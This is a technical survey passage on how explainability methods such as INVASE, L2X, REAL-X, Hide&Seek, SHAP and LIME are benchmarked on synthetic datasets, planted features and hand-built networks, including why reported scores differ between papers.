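A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Suppose the input has only one such set, $M$. Every sufficient set contains a minimal one, so every sufficient set contains $M$. For any feature $i$ in $M$, the set of all features except $i$ does not contain $M$, so it is not sufficient. Changing $i$ alone can therefore change the output, so $M$ is sufficient and each of its features is necessary.

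A method finds $M$ if it selects the smallest set that satisfies the equation exactly. This requires an accurate estimate of $p(y \mid x_S)$ that does not use the choice of features as evidence about $y$, which rules out encoding. The method must also be allowed to select as many features as $M$ contains, and any penalty per feature must be small enough that dropping a feature in $M$ never improves the objective.

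| Case | Condition that fails | What the method may select |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated features | Independence and a single minimal set | Either copy |
| Either-or model at (1, 1) | A single minimal set | Either feature |
| Either-or model at (1, 0) | None | $X_1$, correctly |
| Loan checks with a limit of one | Independence and enough room | The unused summary grade |
| Three bits with a limit of one | Enough room, which leads to encoding | The copied bit without its switch |

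In the noise-free three-bit model, letting a method select two features solves the problem only for some inputs. When $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, the only minimal sufficient set is $\{a, c\}$, which includes the switch feature. When all three bits are 1, $\{a, b\}$ is also sufficient, because the output is 1 whichever bit the model copies. A method can then omit $c$ without encoding anything or losing accuracy. This happens for the half of all inputs where $a$ and $b$ are equal.

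Even a correctly recovered set describes the function that a model computes, and may not show how the model computes it. One program for the either-or model could read $x_1$ first and look at $x_2$ only if $x_1$ is 0. Another could read them in the opposite order. At (1, 1), the first program uses only $x_1$ and the second uses only $x_2$, but they return the same output for every input. No intervention on the inputs can distinguish them, so we have to look inside the program to find out which feature it used.

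## Experiments on data generated from known features

If researchers generate the labels themselves, they know which features determine each label and can count how often a method selects those features. The tests of INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek use the same family of artificial datasets, Syn1 to Syn6.

### The six datasets

Every input has eleven features, $X_1$ to $X_{11}$, which are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Three formulas turn different groups of features into a number $U$:

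$$U_A = X_1X_2, \qquad U_B = X_3^2 + X_4^2 + X_5^2 + X_6^2 - 4,$$

$$U_C = -10\sin(0.2X_7) + |X_8| + X_9 + e^{-X_{10}} - 2.4.$$

The label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^U)$ and 0 otherwise. Syn1 to Syn3 apply one formula to every input, so the same list of features is correct for every input. In Syn4 to Syn6, the sign of the switch feature $X_{11}$ determines which of two formulas applies.

| Dataset | Formula | Relevant features |
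|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | $U_A$ | 1, 2 |
| Syn2 | $U_B$ | 3–6 |
| Syn3 | $U_C$ | 7–10 |
| Syn4 | $U_A$ if $X_{11}<0$, otherwise $U_B$ | 1, 2, 11 or 3–6, 11 |
| Syn5 | $U_A$ if $X_{11}<0$, otherwise $U_C$ | 1, 2, 11 or 7–10, 11 |
| Syn6 | $U_B$ if $X_{11}<0$, otherwise $U_C$ | 3–6, 11 or 7–10, 11 |

For an input to Syn4 whose first six features are 1, 1.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 and 1, the sign of $X_{11}$ determines which label is more likely, and its magnitude has no effect. If $X_{11}$ is −0.3, then $U$ is 1.5 and the label is 1 with probability 0.18. If $X_{11}$ is 0.3, then $U$ is −1.5 and the probability is 0.82.

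The labels are noisy, so even a predictor that knew the formulas would be right only about 63% of the time on Syn1 and 82% on Syn2. It would be right about 73% of the time on Syn4, which mixes the two equally. Syn1 is also hard because neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ alone helps predict the label, so a method has to find them together.

### How often selectors find the switch feature

Jethani and colleagues trained selectors on 10,000 samples each of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 and tested them on another 10,000. For each method, they chose the $k$ or $\lambda$ that gave the highest predictive accuracy. They ran L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a comparison method called BASE-X, which trains its selector and predictor jointly but uses REAL-X's penalty and gradient estimates. Each cell gives percentages for Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 in that order.

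| Method | Inputs where it selects $X_{11}$ | True positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100, 100, 100 | 98.4, 96.7, 93.5 | 10.7, 6.3, 2.6 |
| INVASE | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | 80.6, 80.4, 86.3 | 1.3, 3.1, 1.1 |
| L2X | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | 78.5, 81.1, 81.0 | 22.0, 20.2, 19.0 |
| BASE-X | 35.0, 24.5, 27.2 | 84.7, 75.6, 83.5 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.1 |

REAL-X always selected the switch feature, while the jointly trained methods usually left it out. BASE-X differs from REAL-X only in that it is trained jointly, so their results differ because REAL-X trains the predictor separately, not because it has a better optimiser.

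The proofs about encoding imply that the best jointly trained solution would never select $X_{11}$ on these datasets. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's occasional selections of $X_{11}$ to incomplete optimisation. They attribute L2X's to its selecting a fixed number of features, $k$, which can be more than it needs. L2X's results are consistent with this explanation. On Syn6, four features are enough once the choice of features reveals the sign of $X_{11}$, but the tuned $k$ was 5. L2X therefore had one spare selection for every input, and it selected $X_{11}$ for 61.5% of inputs. On Syn4 and Syn5, the tuned $k$ was 4, which leaves spare selections only when $X_{11}$ is negative.

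A method that found every other relevant feature but never selected the switch feature, $X_{11}$, would still have a true positive rate of 73% on Syn4 and Syn5 and 80% on Syn6, with no false discoveries. Predictive accuracy does not reveal the omission either. On Syn4, INVASE's predictor was 71.3% accurate and REAL-X's was 70.1% accurate, so a user who chose between them by accuracy would choose INVASE, which omitted $X_{11}$ for most inputs.

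### Eight methods on the same data

Ellinson and colleagues ran a wider comparison in 2026 on all six datasets, again with 10,000 training and 10,000 test samples. Six of the eight methods they compared explain individual inputs. The other two, random forests and LASSO, produce one ranking of the features for the whole dataset. A random forest averages many decision trees, and LASSO is a linear model with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

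Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X determine how many features to select. The researchers gave the other methods the number of relevant features, using the larger number, five, for Syn4 and Syn5. Each cell shows the median true positive rate followed by the median false discovery rate over 20 runs, in percent.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
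| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| REAL-X | 100 / 9 | 100 / 4 | 82 / 1 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| SHAP | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
| L2X | 30 / 70 | 75 / 25 | 43 / 57 | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |
| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
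| LASSO | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 | 58 / 55 | 56 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

L2X did no better on Syn4 than picking five of the eleven features at random, which would give a true positive rate of 45% and a false discovery rate of 64%. LIME's result on Syn1 is also at chance level, since picking two features at random would give rates of 18% and 82%.

The other reference point is the best score possible with one fixed list of features. For a list of five features on Syn6, that is a true positive rate of 60% and a false discovery rate of 40%. Both global methods, which select the same features for every input, reached it. The random forest found every relevant feature in Syn1 to Syn3, so it failed on Syn4 to Syn6 because those datasets require a different list for each input.

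Ellinson and colleagues also measured how often each method selected $X_{11}$ in Syn4 to Syn6. The median rate was 100% for Hide&Seek and REAL-X, about 51% for INVASE and about 58% for L2X. INVASE's rate is close to the 50% expected if its selector leaves out $X_{11}$ when its value is on one side of zero, as in the café example.

When the researchers added the switch feature, $X_{11}$, by hand wherever INVASE had missed it, INVASE's true positive rates rose to 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9%. This feature therefore accounted for nearly all of INVASE's omissions on these datasets.

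The uncorrected rates also suggest whether INVASE hid the positive or the negative values of $X_{11}$. Omitting one relevant feature lowers an input's true positive rate by a fifth when five features are relevant and by a third when three are. Hiding only $X_{11}$ in half of all inputs therefore gives an average rate of 90% if those inputs have five relevant features and 83% if they have three. INVASE scored 90% on Syn4 and 83% on Syn5, which is consistent with hiding the positive values in Syn4 and the negative ones in Syn5.

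The problem remained when the training set grew from 10,000 samples to one million. In a single run on each dataset at the larger size, INVASE's true positive rates on Syn4 to Syn6 were 90%, 84% and 90%, almost the same as before. L2X's rate rose from 44% to 83% on Syn4 and from 53% to 91% on Syn6, so its poor results with 10,000 samples came largely from too little training data.

### Why one method gets different scores in different papers

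L2X's true positive rate on Syn4 is 78.5% in the 2021 results and 44% in the 2026 results, although both papers trained on 10,000 samples. INVASE's rate is 80.6% in the 2021 results and 90% in the 2026 results. REAL-X scored 96.7% on Syn5 in the paper that introduced it, but 88% in the later comparison. Several choices contribute to these gaps.

Jethani and colleagues chose INVASE's penalty by predictive accuracy, which gave 0.2, 0.15 and 0.2 on the three switch datasets. Ellinson and colleagues used 0.1, the value from the original INVASE experiments. They report that tuning for prediction would have led them to choose 0.45 or 0.95 and resulted in worse selections. For REAL-X they used 0.15, whereas its inventors had used 0.05 or 0.1. A higher penalty favours selecting fewer features.

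The effect of tuning can be extreme. Ellinson and colleagues added 89 noise features to each dataset, for a total of 100, and scored the results with F1. This measure combines the two rates, where TPR is the true positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot (1 - \text{FDR})}{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FDR})}.$$

On Syn1, INVASE had an F1 of 0% with a penalty of 1.2, the value chosen by tuning for prediction, and 100% with a penalty of 0.6. Someone with real data could not have known to use 0.6, because finding it required knowing the correct features. On Syn6, INVASE scored 84% even with the higher penalty, while Hide&Seek scored 70%. Averaging ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the features, raised Hide&Seek's score to 75%.

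L2X selects a fixed number of features, $k$, for every instance, which limits how well it can do on Syn4. With $k = 5$, at least two of the selected features are irrelevant whenever $X_{11}$ is negative, so L2X's average false discovery rate cannot fall below 20%. With $k = 4$, the minimum is 12.5%, but the true positive rate cannot exceed 90%. These limits explain only a small part of L2X's result in 2026. When Ellinson and colleagues reduced $k$ from 5 to 4 and then 3, its false discovery rate stayed at 65% and its true positive rate fell from 44% to 27%.

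Jethani and colleagues gave every method a selector with three hidden layers and a predictor with two, each 200 units wide, and trained them for 1,000 epochs. Ellinson and colleagues ran each method's published code, in which L2X's selector has two hidden layers of 100 units. The papers also differ in training settings. These differences are the most likely source of the gap between their L2X results, since the amount of data was equal and $k$ has limited importance, but neither paper tests their effects separately.

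The INVASE paper prints the third formula as $-10\sin(2X_7) + 2|X_8| + X_9 + e^{-X_{10}}$, but Ellinson and colleagues found that its code replaces $2X_7$ with $0.2X_7$ and $2|X_8|$ with $|X_8|$, and subtracts 2.4. At $X_7 = 1$, the sine term is −9.1 in the printed version and −2.0 in the code. The printed version gives $X_7$ much more influence and makes the label swing back and forth as $X_7$ grows. Both comparisons above use the formula from the code. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) prints the same version as the INVASE paper, and its formula for Syn2 has three relevant features, numbered 1 to 3, instead of four. Its selector beat INVASE on Syn5 and Syn6, but those figures may not be comparable with results from the code's formula.

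The original papers do not resolve the disagreement. Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X on related data with ten features. In their switch dataset, $X_1$ comes from one of two Gaussians centred at 3 and −3, so it rarely falls near the boundary. They set $k$ to the number of relevant features and reported the median rank each method gave them. L2X did best on the switch dataset and on one built from a formula like $U_C$.

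However, the median rank cannot show whether a method missed the switch feature. If a method ranks the five relevant features first to fifth, their median rank is 3. It is still 3 if the method ranks four of them first to fourth and the switch feature last. L2X could therefore have omitted the switch feature for every input and still received a perfect score.

Their version of the third formula also gives some supposedly relevant features almost no influence. Its sine term, $-100\sin(2X_1)$, exceeds 10 in absolute value for about 94% of inputs. The terms for the other three features rarely add up to that much, so the first feature usually determines the label by itself. The reference answer still counts all four features equally.

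Yoon and colleagues reported that INVASE significantly outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real data. *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, which adapts INVASE to reinforcement learning, gives INVASE's published rates on Syn6 as 90.1% and 7.4%. Ellinson and colleagues give similar figures of 90% and 9%. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* also reran INVASE on Syn4 and found a true positive rate of 98.6%. Omitting a relevant feature lowers an input's true positive rate by at least 20 percentage points, so that run must have selected the switch feature, $X_{11}$, for at least 93% of inputs, compared with 41% in Jethani and colleagues' experiment. Joint training therefore does not always lead the selector to omit the switch feature.

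Even the ranking of the methods can differ between papers. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) scored L2X and INVASE on how well they detected the true features in Syn4 to Syn6. L2X scored 66.0, 64.5 and 73.8, and INVASE scored 57.3, 50.0 and 36.1. L2X therefore ranked above INVASE on all three datasets, whereas Ellinson and colleagues found the reverse. The BIF scores cannot be compared directly with the others because they are not split into the two error rates.

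The best-supported finding is that REAL-X selected the switch feature for essentially every input, while L2X and INVASE missed it for a large share of inputs. This held in both comparisons that measured it. Differences of a few percentage points between methods are much less reliable, particularly since the papers that report them usually introduce one of the methods being compared.

### Correlated features and real records

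Independent features make the task easier than most real records would. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the six tests with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair of features, raising it from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The reference answers stay the same because correlated features are not exact copies and the formulas still use only the listed features. Hide&Seek had the highest average F1 throughout.

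It also selected the switch feature for at least 99% of inputs at every level of correlation. REAL-X's rate never fell below 96%, and L2X's stayed between 53% and 62%. INVASE's rate was erratic, at 55% with no correlation, 6% at $\rho = 0.1$, 72% at 0.2 and 84% at 0.9. Each setting was run only once, so these swings may be due more to chance in training than to correlation. Leaving out $X_{11}$ on only one side of zero would still keep it in about half of the explanations. In the 6% run, the selector must therefore have left it out on both sides for most inputs, which it can do when the other selected features reveal which formula applies.

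Ellinson and colleagues also tried a version of Hide&Seek that takes its replacement values from knockoffs, which are artificial features built to vary together as the real ones do. Knockoffs did not improve the selections on the independent data, and on Syn6 they lowered the true positive rate from 98% to 89%. They also did worse than ordinary replacement on the correlated data.

A harder test combined real features with artificial labels. The researchers took records of 30,000 credit card holders, with 23 features each, and generated labels by applying the formulas for Syn1 to Syn6 to eleven of the features. Ten of these were strongly correlated financial amounts, including the credit limit, monthly bills and monthly payments. The eleventh, age, was the switch feature. The table gives the median true positive and false discovery rates over 20 runs, in percent.

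| Label formula | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 22 |
| Syn2 | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Syn3 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 63 / 11 |
| Syn4 | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Syn5 | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Syn6 | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

Hide&Seek had the best F1 on the three datasets with a switch, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 3% or 4% on the independent data. Up to 41% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant.

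On Syn2, INVASE selected exactly the right features, while Hide&Seek found only 67% of them. If the features follow the order in which the paper lists them, the four relevant ones are bills from four consecutive months. Bills from neighbouring months are so similar that a method can drop one, or use another in its place, with little loss of accuracy. This could explain why Hide&Seek and REAL-X made mistakes, but not why INVASE avoided them.

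Predictive performance was again a poor guide to how well a method selected features. Ellinson and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. On Syn2, Hide&Seek selected features less accurately than INVASE but had a higher AUROC, 0.885 compared with 0.863. On the real labels, which record whether each customer defaulted, Hide&Seek's AUROC was 0.770 and INVASE's was 0.771. The correct features for those labels are unknown, and the near tie gives no reason to expect that the two methods selected the same ones.

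The researchers ran a similar test on Californian housing records, using longitude to determine which other features the label depended on. In the western region the label depended on the numbers of rooms and bedrooms, in the middle one on population and household size, and in the eastern one on income and the age of the houses. Hide&Seek had a true positive rate of 97% and a false discovery rate of 17%. The corresponding rates were 84% and 17% for INVASE, and 79% and 10% for REAL-X. L2X scored 52% and 48%, not far from the 43% and 57% expected from choosing three of the seven features at random.

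### Image tests and suppressor variables

In the tests so far, a feature either enters the formula for the label or is irrelevant. A suppressor variable carries no information about the label by itself, but it helps a model remove noise from a feature that does, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

Suppose a pixel $A$ gets one unit of brightness if an object is present and another if a lamp is on. A background pixel $B$ gets one unit if the lamp is on. The object and the lamp are independent, each with probability one half, and the label $Y$ is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. Then $B$ has zero mutual information with $Y$, and $A$ has half a bit, because a brightness of 1 could come from either the object or the lamp. Together the two pixels determine the label, since $Y = A - B$, so a good model will use the background pixel.

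Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image tests to measure how suppressors affect explanations. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four blocks, one like a T and one like an L. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, the image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background's values instead of adding to them.
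- In the rigid task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, and the label depends on whether the two have the same sign or opposite signs relative to the background.

Each task came with three kinds of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape carries information about the noise inside it and can act as a suppressor. The accuracy of the trained models suggests that they used this information. In the linear task, a linear model was right 89.7% of the time with independent noise and 100% of the time with smoothed noise, even though the shape was fainter in the smoothed noise.

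Clark and colleagues trained linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, the last of which are designed for images. They then applied 16 attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, to images that the models classified correctly. Since these methods score every pixel, one of the measures was the share of the total score that fell on the shapes:

$$\text{importance mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F^+} s_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

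where $s_i$ is the size of pixel $i$'s score and $F^+$ is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, $F^+$ includes both possible positions, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

Performance varied so much between tasks and models that Clark and colleagues could not name a best method. In most cases, explanations were worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, which marks edges in the image without using the model. The shapes in the rigid task were unusually conspicuous, which may have helped the filter. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed partly to ignore suppressors, did well on the linear task and best on XOR, but poorly when the shapes could move.

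These results depend on treating a suppressor as a wrong answer. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label or a connection to it by construction. That definition suits explaining the data, but not the model. In the lamp example, a model that computes $A - B$ uses the background pixel $B$, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The formal goal of instance-wise selection also requires $B$ whenever $A = 1$, because $A$ alone then leaves both labels equally likely.

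The lamp example also shows that the reference answer can depend on something no model could learn from the data. Suppose a program draws $B$ by a coin flip, then sets $A$ equal to $B$ or one higher by another flip, and computes the label as $A - B$. Every combination of $A$, $B$ and $Y$ occurs exactly as often as before, so training would produce the same models. But $B$ now helps generate the label, so an explanation that includes $B$ would be correct, while the same explanation of the same model would count as a false discovery in the original version.

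### The model may not use the features that generated the data

In Syn1 to Syn6 too, the features that determine the labels may differ from those the model uses. Chen, Song and colleagues applied L2X to a trained neural network and took the network's low error rate as evidence that it had learned the relevant features and ignored the rest. That conclusion would follow if the network reproduced the label probabilities exactly for every input, because the features are independent and every combination of values can occur. But real networks only approximate these probabilities, and they can come close to the best possible accuracy while ignoring a feature with little influence or giving some weight to noise.

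Comparisons with SHAP can depend on how well the model it explains has learned the data. Unlike the selectors, SHAP needs a separate model to explain, and Ellinson and colleagues gave it an ensemble of decision trees. When they increased the training data from 10,000 samples to one million, SHAP's true positive rate on Syn1 rose from 64% to 98%. SHAP's method had not changed, so the trees had most likely learned the product $X_1X_2$ more accurately. With the smaller sample, SHAP may have scored lower because it correctly showed that the trees relied partly on noise. LIME's rate on Syn1 rose only from 19% to 24%, so its errors there probably have another cause.

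Correlated records widen the gap between the features the formula uses and those the network uses. If a network trained on the credit data uses the June bill where the formula used the May bill, an explanation that selects June is right about the network but wrong about the formula. This could account for some of the false discoveries in the credit test. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with omissions, since a model may need only some of the pixels in a shape, and an explanation limited to those pixels is equally correct. Their importance mass accuracy therefore doesn't penalise omissions, but it still penalises pixels outside the shapes, even if the model used them.

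## Experiments on models whose reasons are known

To judge an explanation of a model, researchers need to know which features the model uses, and they cannot learn this just from knowing how its training data was generated. They can build a model whose reasons can be read directly from it, alter the data so that a model can succeed only by using a planted feature, or randomise a trained model's weights and check that its explanations change.

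### A text model that ignores most of each review

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) tested LIME, SHAP and L2X on a neural network that rates beers from written reviews. Separate versions of the network rate appearance, aroma and palate from 0 to 1. Each version has a selector that picks words from the review and a predictor that sees only those words. The explainers are applied to the selector and predictor together, and the test is whether they identify the words this combined model used.

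A word that the selector leaves out could still affect the rating. In the paper's example, the selector picks only "very" from "The movie was very good" and the predictor returns 1, so "good" affects the rating without being selected. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake, which is a form of encoding. To exclude it, they gave the selector its own selection as a new input and kept a review only if the selector picked every word again. In the example, the selector picks nothing when given only "very", so that review is discarded. For the reviews they kept, deleting all the unselected words at once doesn't change the rating, because the predictor still receives the same words.

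Each remaining review also had to contain a clearly relevant word, defined as a selected word whose removal changes the predictor's rating by at least 0.1. The two filters left about 12% to 23% of the reviews, depending on the aspect. The table gives the percentage of these reviews with each error for appearance, aroma and palate, in that order.

| Explainer | Top-ranked word is unselected | An unselected word outranks a clearly relevant one |
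|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2, 14.8, 2.9 | 24.4, 32.1, 13.9 |
| SHAP | 4.7, 4.2, 2.7 | 16.8, 13.5, 9.2 |
| L2X | 6.6, 13.0, 12.8 | 28.9, 31.6, 29.8 |

All three did far better than chance, since a word picked at random would be unselected about nine times in ten. But L2X did worse than SHAP on both measures for every aspect, even though the test was meant for selection methods. Camburu and colleagues suspect that the fixed $k$ caused this. They set it to 23, 18 and 13, the average numbers of words human annotators highlighted, but the network usually had only one or two clearly relevant words. Measuring ranking errors also puts L2X at a disadvantage, because it is trained to choose a good set of words, not to order the words within the set.

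In at least one palate review, though, the set itself was wrong, because the only clearly relevant word, "gorgeous", was not in L2X's top 13. L2X ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, and a human judge could easily have accepted that answer.

The guarantee about unselected words can fail because the effects of two such words can cancel out. Suppose the selector picks "good" from "not only good" but "not" from "not good". Deleting "not only" leaves the selection unchanged, so the review passes the filter. But deleting only the word "only" leaves "not good", which reverses the rating. An explainer that ranked "only" first would be counted as wrong, even though there is a good case for that ranking. How often this happens in beer reviews is unknown.

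### Models that add up separate effects

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of simpler functions,

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each $D_j$ is a small group of features. The value of each term is that group's exact contribution. For $F(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3$ at the input (2, 3, 4), the contributions are 6 and 4. LIME and SHAP give every feature its own score, so the researchers add the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and compare the total with 6. This is lenient, since an explainer that gave all 6 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$ would lose no marks.

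They generated 2,000 such models and tested LIME, SHAP and three other explainers. SHAP's estimates stayed closest to the true contributions, but every explainer became less accurate as the models had more features, more interactions, and more features in each interaction. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, so a switch feature always interacts with the features it controls.

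The researchers then trained additive models on records of house prices, reoffending and credit risk, and on small images of digits. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the explained and true contributions are in the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the records and 0.049 on the digits. LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features, had errors of 0.11 to 0.21 in the cases where it ran. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than plain SHAP. But when features are correlated, observational Shapley values such as SHAPR's can credit features that the model does not use.

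An explainer's scores should also add up to the model's output, so the researchers checked whether the explainers with the most accurate totals were also the most faithful. The rank correlation between accuracy of the total and faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across datasets and models. Each correlation was calculated from at most five explainers, but such a wide range gives little reason to treat an accurate total as evidence that the individual scores are faithful.

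### Networks with weights set by hand

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge, so they chose the weights themselves instead of relying on training.

Their main network names the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. For a target colour with red, green and blue values $(R, G, B)$, it computes

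$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

at every pixel. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each $I$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so $C$ is 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the matches. Every patch pixel therefore matters equally, in favour of its own colour and against the others. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it is not a toy in size.

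Zhang and colleagues counted a method as passing if its F1 score against the known pixels was at least 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey. Whether LIME passed depended on how the software divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often marked evidence for a colour as evidence against it.

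Two of the methods are closely related to feature selection. One, which fits a mask to each image, found most of the supporting pixels but also many that did not support the answer. The other, information bottleneck attribution, passed the test and was the most faithful of the three methods that the researchers judged only on supporting pixels.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of small networks that each isolate one behaviour, like unit tests for software. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature sets the weight of a numerical one. In the conflict test, one feature can cancel another. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) of four methods on the hand-built networks.

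| Method | Interaction | Conflict | Logical "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

No method is best in every experiment. The reference scores come from replacing features with a baseline, usually zero, so another baseline could change which answers count as right. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with a reference value, had an average error of 62.9 on a network with irrelevant features. Lee and colleagues traced this error to a normalisation step in a popular library, and it fell to zero once they corrected that step.

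*AttributionLab* does not cover transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Tracr* (2023) proposes using transformers compiled from programs for this kind of experiment. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses a much simpler "ideal model" that returns the share of an object's pixels present in the input, which the paper acknowledges is less realistic than a deep network.

### Planted features in images and text

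Researchers can test ordinarily trained networks by planting a feature in the data, provided that the network needs that feature to predict the label. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained models on images composed of an object and a background, and found that some methods tend to highlight unimportant features. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) objected in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model can rely on either the object or the background if both predict the label.

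Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned each label by a coin flip, so that nothing in the original image predicted it. They then altered part of every image with the new positive label, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of hue. A model that does not use the alteration has a chance of less than one in $10^{43}$ of scoring 95% on 200 test images, so a model that reaches that score almost certainly uses it.

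Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, a correct attribution should fall almost entirely within the region where the alteration can appear. None of the five methods tested, including gradients, LIME and SHAP, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have placed 40% there. Methods often located a watermark more easily than the place where one was missing, although a model can use either equally well.

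For text, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They tested two rationale models, which pair a selector with a predictor, as the beer-rating network does. One selector learned by reinforcement learning, as INVASE's does, and the other learned through a smooth approximation to yes-or-no choices. Each had a target share of words to select.

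Both selected the articles almost perfectly, except that the smooth version tended to pick the first few words of a review when the target was lowest. A network with an attention mechanism did much worse, placing 8.6% of its attention on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

In a second version of the task, only the articles in one half of each review followed the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. The rationale models were still more than 97% accurate and selected almost only articles, but the one trained by reinforcement learning often selected uninformative articles and left out informative ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be because models are difficult to train this way.

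Another possible explanation is the training objective. A single informative article reveals the label, so once the selection contains one, the method can fill the remaining places with any words without losing accuracy. The prediction does depend on the selection, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the articles in both halves mattered.

Later work still relies on weaker guarantees. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds and assumes that a trained model uses the shapes. The backgrounds carry no information about the class, but a model could recognise a square from one corner, and an explanation that correctly showed only that corner would score lower. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews the alternative of changing parts of an image and using the model's responses as the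 reference. This bases the reference on the model's behaviour, but changing one part at a time would miss redundant evidence, as in the either-or model.

### Planted words that work in pairs

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted word cues in text datasets. In the simplest version, one invented word determines the label. In another, that word counts only if a second invented word, the switch feature, appears in the same text. In the last, the order of two words determines the label.

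They added enough altered examples to enlarge each dataset by 20%, then checked that the networks had learned the cue. On texts where only the cue predicted the label, these networks were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks of the same design trained on the original data were 50% accurate. They tested both BERT, which is a transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence.

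The table gives precision on short film reviews. Precision is the share of the top one or two ranked words that were planted. Each cell lists the results for the single word, the word with a switch, and the ordered pair.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-word baseline | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 |
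| LIME with 3,000 samples | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 |

On two-word cues, gradient size is the best method for finding the words that drive BERT's predictions and the worst for the LSTM's. A method that finds one word of the pair and misses the other gets a precision of about 0.5. On a dataset of toxic comments, a reader would have to go 26 words down the LSTM's gradient ranking, on average, to find both the cue and its switch. Success on single words therefore did not predict success on pairs. These results come from one trained network per setting, so small differences mean little.

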